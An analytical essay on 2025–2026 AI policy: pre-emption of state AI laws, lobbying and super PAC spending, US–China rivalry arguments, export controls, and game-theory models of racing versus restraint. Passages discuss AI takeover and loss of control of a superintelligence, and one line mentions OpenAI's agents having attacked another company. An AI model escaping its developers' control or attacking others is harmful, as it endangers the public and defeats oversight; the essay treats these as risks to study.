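Under federal pre-emption, a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, when Congress had no safety law ready to replace them. Popular Information reports that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, lobbied aggressively that year for a ban on state regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed in December.

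President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Popular Information reported that a leaked draft of the order drew directly on an Andreessen Horowitz memo. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits can put pressure on a state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and that Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

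In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced safety audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer groups objected.

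The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced on 23 July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, Trahan published a revised outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

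The industry's trade groups still want uniform rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by CCIA's economist that pre-emption would benefit the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on his assumption about adoption. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, criticised the three-year freeze at a debate with CCIA's president, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

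### OpenAI's call for national rules

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. He asked for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, and notify any organisation whose security controls a model had breached and whose systems or data it had accessed. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) says he also asked for compulsory alignment tests before deployment, but Lehane's essay mentions such a test only as one OpenAI had adopted for its own Astra model.

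NDTV reports that critics close to the White House made the familiar charge that such rules protect the leading companies. Lehane's text partly addresses this charge, since the rules would bind only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and he opposes using safety rules to restrict open-weight models.

Lehane did not endorse any federal bill. He wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which leaves OpenAI free to oppose any particular bill. OpenAI's June agenda supported overriding state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. This was a large change from 2025, when it lobbied for a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them.

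| Company | Supported | Opposed or sought to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The amended SB 1047, cautiously; SB 53; New York's law; a federal minimum that states may exceed in most areas | The original SB 1047; state laws that its draft federal bill of October 2026 would have overridden |
| OpenAI | SB 53 after it became law, and a stricter version in 2026; the New York and Illinois laws; SB 813; mandatory national rules | SB 1047; SB 53 before it became law; state AI laws in general in 2025 |
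| Google and Meta | The voluntary White House accord, which the other three also signed | SB 1047, on which both sent letters of concern |
| xAI | SB 1047, through Musk | Colorado's AI Act, in court |

OpenAI's position has varied more with a bill's stage than with its content. It opposed or withheld support from California's safety bills while their outcome was uncertain, and supported SB 53 and SB 813 once legislators had passed them. An exception came in August 2026, when it requested specific duties that no legislature had yet adopted. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

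### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. One, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation and opposes separate state rules. The other, Public First, supports stricter oversight.

According to Scripps News, federal records showed that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Los Angeles Times attributes $100 million of the network's money to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, and $25 million to Brockman and his wife, Anna. It also says that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the network, although OpenAI insists that the two are independent. None of these accounts lists a gift from OpenAI itself. NDTV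 Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

Anthropic gave its own money, so its contributions are better evidence of its policy than Brockman's gift is of OpenAI's. It had contributed $20 million by June, and Scripps News later reported that the company had provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action. That share, about $40 million, was small for a company of Anthropic's size, equal to about 0.05% of the $81 billion it raised in its share offering that November. Public First has its own transparency problem, because the Los Angeles Times found that millions more came from donors whose names are not public.

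NDTV Profit counted the results soon after election day. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Average spending per candidate | $1.1 million | $3.7 million |

Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't mean that its money was more effective, because a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. If a group backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and eight who each had a 50% chance, it should expect 42 of the 48 to win even if its money changed nothing. If another group backed 17 candidates who each had a 40% chance, it should expect about seven to win. Ten wins would suggest that its money had helped, although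 luck alone would produce ten or more about 9% of the time.

Leading the Future's actual choices somewhat resembled the first group's. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that in the general election Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in seats widely seen as safe. In one of its riskier races, its network spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost. Both networks concentrated on party primaries, where a few hundred thousand dollars can matter more. Public First, for instance, spent over $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary in North Carolina.

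Public First's ten wins are not clear proof of its influence either. Democrats did well across the country, and two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so some of the group's candidates would have won without its support.

Money given to a likely winner can still buy access. Leading the Future spent nearly $600,000 on Representative Jimmy Panetta, who afterwards stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". But it spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Access is probably most useful for blocking laws, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents have to win over only 41 senators.

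### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks mostly avoided each other, and few of their advertisements mentioned AI. The main exception was the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where Bores was running. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target. Its opening advertisement claimed that his RAISE Act would "crush innovation". According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores was not close to being the front-runner then, and the attack boosted his campaign. By June 2026 he was near the top of the polls.

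Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million for him. A third group, funded mainly by one Anthropic employee and one OpenAI employee, spent more than $1.7 million supporting him. Bores lost on 23 June and blamed AI "oligarchs". Miller and colleagues write that the industry's money defeated him, but the groups supporting him spent about twice as much as the network attacking him, and much of their money also came from the AI industry. Either the attacks were far more effective per dollar or other factors decided the race, such as the strength of his rivals.

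The defeat might still discourage other legislators from sponsoring safety bills, since they now know that doing so can attract $8 million of hostile advertising. But Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, both won House seats in November with help from Public First. Leading the Future also lost support because of the Bores race. Brockman withdrew his gift, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, stopped backing it.

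### What each view predicted

Critics who expect large companies to use safety rules against small ones predicted that start-up investors would object to such rules and that OpenAI would support audits and monitoring that it can afford more easily than a newcomer can, as it did in 2026. They did not predict that Anthropic would support a law that exempts smaller companies, or that OpenAI would ask Congress for similar exemptions and defend open-weight models. They have even more trouble explaining OpenAI's campaign against SB 1047, a bill that would have required audits OpenAI could easily have afforded.

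If companies mainly want common rules so that they can slow down safely, they would ask for laws that also bind their competitors. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its gifts to Public First fit that view, as does OpenAI's call for national rules. OpenAI's 2025 lobbying for a moratorium on state laws does not fit, because the moratorium would have left its competitors bound by no rules. Even the actions that fit are limited evidence, since SB 53 requires developers to publish and report information but does not require anyone to slow down.

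Most of what happened in 2024 and 2025 fits the view that companies use their influence to weaken rules: the campaign against SB 1047, the narrowing of SB 53, the attempted moratorium and the founding of Leading the Future. But that view would not have led us to expect that Anthropic would spend about $40 million to help elect stricter regulators, or that OpenAI would ask California to strengthen a law it had fought. OpenAI changed its position after its own agents had attacked another company and while voters were turning against AI, so it may have developed new fears about the technology or decided that regulation was coming anyway. Trahan's bill could help distinguish these explanations, because it would impose audits on OpenAI and leave stricter state laws in force.

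## How companies use rivalry with China in arguments about regulation

American companies cite rivalry with China in support of contradictory policies. OpenAI and the donors behind Leading the Future have cited it as a reason for lighter rules at home. Anthropic cites it as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them there. Each policy would also benefit its proponents, so the case for it depends on whether the claims about China are true.

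### The claim that safety rules would let China win

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its advice on a planned national strategy, the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data, all of which would be profitable for OpenAI.

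Altman used the argument long before OpenAI had a product to regulate. According to the New Yorker, he told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

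The super PAC Leading the Future pledged to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". One of its early advertisements, for the Texas Republican Chris Gober, praised investment in American technology as a way to beat China and never mentioned AI (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among the group's donors, had already paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm invests in companies that might have to comply with such laws.

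Technology companies have cited competition with China in opposing quite different rules. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones, and the AI Now Institute has documented similar arguments against antitrust and privacy rules. Since the same argument can be used against all of these rules, it probably depends little on the details of any of them.

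The argument has nevertheless persuaded the president. On 21 May 2026 Trump put off signing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes him explaining, "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before release. A voluntary framework could have slowed American companies only if they felt unable to refuse. Trump signed an order with a voluntary 30-day test period on 2 June.

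Whether a rule endangers the American lead depends on what it delays. Suppose American companies are 26 weeks ahead, and a law makes them test each model for two weeks before release but lets them keep developing the next one during the tests. Every American model reaches customers two weeks later, so the lead in released models falls to 24 weeks and stays there. But if the law also stops work on the next model for two weeks each time, the delays add up. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Over three generations, that could shorten the lead by six to nine months if American developers made no other progress while waiting and Chinese companies didn't slow down. California's SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information, need not delay a model at all.

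### How far Chinese models are behind

Early in 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them. By September 2026 he thought American models were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks China is so far behind that a slowdown would not threaten Western dominance.

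Amodei and the institute both have a reason to favor the estimates they give. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales, and the case for them is strongest if the lead is real but fragile. Its paper on the competition in 2028 describes one future in which democracies have a commanding lead because policymakers acted in time, and another in which China is close behind because they did not. The institute wants an international halt, and a short lead makes it look futile for the United States to stop alone. Their estimates overlap even though they want very different policies, which is somewhat reassuring.

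The size of the gap also depends on which models one compares. Outsiders mostly see released models, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, so a comparison of public models would have understated the American lead. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more advanced one, also complicates the comparison. American officials have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of copying American technology this way, while Beijing calls distillation common practice. A company that relies on distillation may get close to the leader but be unable to overtake it, because it needs a better model to learn from.

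### Export controls as a way to gain time

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on sales to China in October 2022. Amodei argues that such controls make a safe slowdown possible. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, so limiting China's supply should slow its progress and increase the American lead. If controls extended that lead from six months to eighteen, American companies could use a year of it for safety research and still be six months ahead.

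The September 2026 essay therefore combines pacing with demands aimed at China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres in other countries. Amodei openly named two interests besides safety when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

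Amodei supported export controls before he supported slowing down. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that allied democracies build powerful AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that democracies could turn their superiority into "a durable advantage", perhaps an "eternal 1991". He still supports the same policy on chips, but its stated purpose has widened from winning to include gaining time for safety. He may simply have become more worried about the technology, but a Chinese reader has grounds to suspect that winning is still the aim.

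Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stronger chip controls, because it competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips. Semafor noted in March 2025 that Anthropic's support for stronger controls set it apart from Microsoft and Nvidia. But Anthropic has given up some sales for its position. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, said that in September 2025 it became the only frontier developer to refuse customers worldwide that are majority-owned by companies based in China or other restricted places. Without a figure for the lost revenue, outsiders can't tell how costly a signal this is.

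Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. DeepSeek is the obvious counterexample, because it came close to American models in some respects, at lower cost and despite the controls. Yet Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called the controls "even more existentially important" than before. His demands about smuggling and foreign data centres imply that the controls have gaps. There is also some evidence that the controls work. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese developers, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital.

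Even if export controls lengthen the lead, nothing obliges the leader to use it to improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for this purpose. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he assumed Washington would want to. They argue that the Trump administration has instead sought global dominance in AI and shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human aims. Amodei's proposed law would partly answer this objection by making American developers slow down, but export controls alone would not. Rendall and his co-authors add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so controls can only gain time.

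### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling its chips abroad, calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks argues for allowing chip exports on strategic grounds. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own, and he defines victory as a world that runs on American technology.

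The administration has moved some way towards this view. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), it angered national security experts by deciding to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues report that it later allowed exports of the H200 under certain conditions.

The argument assumes that Chinese companies with access to American chips will keep buying them, and that China's own chipmakers will therefore grow more slowly. That is plausible if companies simply choose the best chip at the best price, but less so if the Chinese government, which has seen the United States cut off supplies once and knows it could do so again, influences the decision. The government might buy American chips to train models now and still fund a domestic industry. The sales would then speed up Chinese AI without creating lasting dependence on them.

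Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and Nvidia is about when AGI will arrive. The chips China gets now matter most if AGI is a few years away, while market share and the growth of a Chinese chip industry matter more if it is decades away or never comes. Transformer reports that several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is close. That view is consistent with their support for chip sales, but it weakens the claim that a few weeks of safety testing could lose a decisive race.

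### Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique of the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that talk of a race got ahead of any real one. He says the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", though he does not deny that China competes in AI. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he also finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He warns that the story could become true if China comes to believe it has to race.

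Chinese policy since then mostly supports his view. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". It has also made no concerted move to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. The government could leave a secret programme out of its published plans, but it would find it hard to hide the transfer of so many chips.

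The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said they are pursuing AGI, though with far less money than American companies. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its share offering, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. China's shortage of chips also makes its restraint hard to interpret. A government that could not win a race for computing power might focus on applications whether or not it wanted superintelligence, and supporters of export controls could take its restraint as proof that the controls work. If China obtains many more American chips and still puts applications first, Ó hÉigeartaigh's case will be much stronger.

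American policy has been inconsistent. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and the 2025 Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to reach superintelligence first would hardly sell its rival the chips to compete. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about China does not cast doubt on the clearest race by late 2026, which was between American companies using their models to build better ones.

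Commercial motives only partly explain the story's success. Transformer traces the Biden administration's thinking partly to research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, so some people who spread the idea feared the technology and were not selling it. Transformer discloses that the same foundation is its main funder. Its article also draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it does not independently confirm his view.

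### The Chinese response to Amodei's plan

The day after Amodei published his September essay, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial claims that Amodei wants to strangle Chinese AI to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. It cites his proposals to ban sales of chips and chipmaking machines, crack down on distillation, and protect model weights from theft. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026) quotes the editorial's conclusion that he aims to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from AI governance.

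Chinese officials also responded, but accounts differ on which ministry spoke. According to Stan, the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...". The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. Chinese researchers made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, observed that Amodei seeks to slow China down while accepting that pacing will eventually need its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

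The Chinese reading is right that Amodei wants to keep the American lead, as he says himself, but it is less convincing about his motives. Embedded evaluators constrain Anthropic whatever China does, and protecting model weights from theft also keeps them from criminals. He does not propose to exclude China from governance, since his third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. But the terms favour the United States. China would be asked to slow down even though it is behind, while the United States limited its supply of chips. It would have no assurance that the limits would end once it complied.

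Some Western commentators had reached a similar view before Beijing did. In June The Decoder, a technology news site, described an earlier essay by Amodei as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Even in its attack on Amodei, the Global Times treated losing control of AI as a real risk and warned that excluding China would increase it.

### How a case for leniency at home affects agreement abroad

Foreign governments also hear what American companies tell US legislators. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the US government released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Their opponents could now make the American companies' argument in reverse, that Chinese rules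 would let the United States win.

This can spoil an agreement that both governments want, as the payoffs from the earlier example of two companies show. If racing alone is worth only 2 to each government, less than the 3 it gets when both slow down, each would slow down if it expected the other to. But if Beijing hears so much about winning that it concludes Washington values racing alone at 4, it will expect Washington to race whatever China does. Beijing will then race, because it expects to get 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Washington will race in response, and the companies that warned of a race will appear to have been right.

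The argument also limits what American leaders can offer. A president who has told voters that any restraint hands victory to China will struggle to convince them that a mutual slowdown isn't a defeat. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

Supporters of a large US lead reply that it gives the US something to bargain with, and that China will accept limits only once it sees that it can't win. That may be true if China believes the US would stop at an agreed limit, but China has little reason to believe this when the lead is built on a promise of permanent dominance. Hostile language does not rule out talks, though. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" on 14 September 2026, and before the end of the month his government had agreed to a dialogue on AI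 with China.

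## The argument that rival states share an interest in avoiding catastrophe

Some researchers argue that the United States and China have reason to restrain AI development together even if they remain hostile. They reason that if a developer lost control of a superintelligence, both countries would suffer, whichever of them had built it. In their view, racing makes that outcome more likely, restraint makes it less likely, and the added safety is worth more to each country than the advantages it would give up. If these premises are true, both countries would be better off holding back than racing each other. That doesn't mean either will hold back, since each might do even better by racing while the other waits.

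### How well the premises hold

The premise about shared harm is the easiest to defend. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that people who want the United States to race expect superintelligence to overpower any army. A system that strong would also endanger the country that built it if it stopped obeying its developers.

Other AI dangers are less evenly shared. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five routes to a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths: an AI takeover, the misuse of an obedient AI, a war to stop a rival's project, a chain of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. A government might hope that winning the race would protect it from misuse by its enemies, but winning wouldn't protect it from an AI that its own developers can't control.

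The argument that racing raises the risk is mostly that it leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of progress, each generation of models stays at the frontier for six months instead of twelve, and safety researchers have half as long to study it before a more dangerous one replaces it. Racing also makes their findings less useful, because a test that reveals a dangerous model only helps if someone is willing to stop work on it.

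Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with research, so a slowdown would delay safety work too. That is a fair point about technical research, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that addressing several of the dangers also requires laws, institutions and agreements between states, which better AI would not produce much faster. These arguments do not establish how much a given delay would reduce the risk.

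Restraint by two governments lowers the risk only if they control most of the dangerous projects and make good use of the extra time. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build artificial general intelligence. Few of those could pay for a frontier training run today, but that may change as algorithms improve. Restraint also has drawbacks, including delayed medical advances and the loss of any chance to dominate the rival. Whether it is worthwhile despite these drawbacks depends on how large the danger is.

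### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The name comes from a story in which police offer each of two suspects a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Both testify, and both serve longer than if they had both kept quiet.

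In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt whatever he expects the other to hunt, since a hunter who waits for the stag alone will go hungry. The outcome is stable whether both hunt the stag or both hunt hares, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. The two AI companies in the earlier example were in a prisoner's dilemma when racing alone was worth 4 to each, and in a stag hunt when it was worth 2.

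Suppose two governments each decide whether to race towards superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, with no risk of catastrophe. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets -10. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each gets 0. If a catastrophe happens, each government gets -100 instead.

If the risk is 1% when only one government races, that government can expect 99% of 10 minus 1% of 100, which is 8.9, and the government that held back can expect -10.9. If the risk is 2% when both race, each can expect -2. The same arithmetic for higher risks gives the other rows of the table.

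| Risk with one racer / two racers | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 2% | 3 | 8.9 | -10.9 | -2 |
| 8% / 12% | 3 | 1.2 | -17.2 | -12 |
| 10% / 20% | 3 | -1 | -19 | -20 |

At 1% and 2%, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that races gets 8.9 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and -2 rather than -10.9 if its rival also races. Both therefore race and get -2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

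At 8% and 12%, the two governments are in a stag hunt. Racing against a restrained rival now yields only 1.2, so a government that expects restraint should hold back and get 3. But if it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because -12 is better than -17.2. Being left behind is so bad here that holding back has the higher expected payoff only when a government is more than about 74% confident that the other will hold back too.

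When the risk of catastrophe is 10% with one racer and 20% with two, holding back is best whatever the rival does. It yields 3 rather than -1 if the rival holds back, and -19 rather than -20 if the rival races. The one-point advantage against a racing rival would disappear if a catastrophe subtracted 100 from each government's other payoff instead of replacing it, because racing and holding back would then both yield -20. If two racers raised the risk to only 15%, a government facing a racing rival would do better to race too, and the game would be a stag hunt again.

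With these payoffs, the game leaders think they are playing depends on the risk they perceive. How much they fear defeat also matters. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote from a paper on superintelligence strategy, expresses the opposite preference. If leaders consider being left behind as bad as extinction and score it at -100, even risks of 10% and 20% produce a stag hunt, and each government has to be about 95% sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

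### A model with a leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Each of two states either races or pauses. If a racing state gets to superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A pausing state takes every precaution, which makes it safe but slower. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the prize for winning safely.

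In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, pausing alone can be a severe handicap. When it is, the paper's formulas imply that both states race if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. This last threshold is high because pausing alone lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, since the racing rival has an 82% chance of winning.

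The thresholds fall if the outcome of the race is harder to predict or if the loser keeps some of the technology's benefits. When Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty in their model, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A large lead changes the result. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both paused, and a catastrophe would do twice as much harm as winning would do good. The leader should then pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard should race, because it would almost certainly lose if it paused. This complicates Amodei's case for export controls, because in this model a longer American lead can also make China less willing to pause.

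Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence, but a "pause" in their formulas is milder. When both states pause, one of them still eventually wins the prize, without risk. That is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban, which would require each side to give up more. The paper is a preprint that has not undergone peer review. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

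### Why racing might be self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, rather than from an estimate of the risk, and ask what else those assumptions imply. The main assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. Its abilities would have to improve very quickly for that to happen, since otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene in time. But developers are also most likely to lose control when improvement is very fast, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more powerful one and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

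This argument is stronger on how bad a loss of control would be than on how likely it is. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could defeat every army has to accept that losing control of it would be a disaster. But a general could consistently believe that the technology will be both overwhelmingly powerful and controllable, as he believes his missiles are. Fast progress makes that belief less reasonable, though not absurd.

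Katzke and Futerman add two more dangers for the winner. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might go to war before the project is finished. If the project succeeds, the company or officials in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. They make the second point about American democracy, but leaders in Beijing might also hesitate to give one group of engineers and officials the means to replace them.

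A government might race despite a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence project would escape control. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which they consider just as bad, whether or not China controls it. To them, racing is half as dangerous as holding back. But the 20% depends partly on policy. If an agreement that the United States could verify reduced it to 5%, the same leaders would do better to hold back.

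Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that they think supporters of racing have in mind, and change them in three steps:

| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
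| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas and the last is a stag hunt. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter, so they are the authors' judgements rather than measurements.

Their doubts about dominance are well founded. A country whose AI is many generations ahead might dominate the others, but a one-generation lead might not be enough, and a long lead is hard to keep if rivals can steal models. They place AI companies at level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, while stopping the best-resourced states would take level five.

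The final step is more open to challenge. It raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would make AI safer and might reduce the risk of war. Someone who doubts that the two governments could keep an agreement would reject that increase. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have set the lone racer's payoff lower, since a country racing alone can lose control of its AI too. They deduct the dangers of a race only from the payoff when both countries race.

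They argue that no government can be certain its rival will race, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. They take no position on what a government should do if it is certain.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, bring these concerns into the study of international relations. They describe three ways a race could go wrong for the United States: China could win, the competition could lead to war, or both countries could lose control of the technology. They observe that governments can count planes and missiles but have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI. Two governments could therefore enter a war that each expects to win.

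Leonard Dung is an author of this paper, of *Against racing to AGI* and of the study by Roussel and colleagues. Agreement among the three therefore supports the argument less than agreement among three independent studies would.

### Whether leaders believe in the danger

A president who believes the risks are 1% and 2% faces a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true figures are. Rendall and colleagues concede that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They also warn that governments may become complacent if developers appear to have advanced AI under control, just as decades without a nuclear war have encouraged governments to act as if deterrence will never fail.

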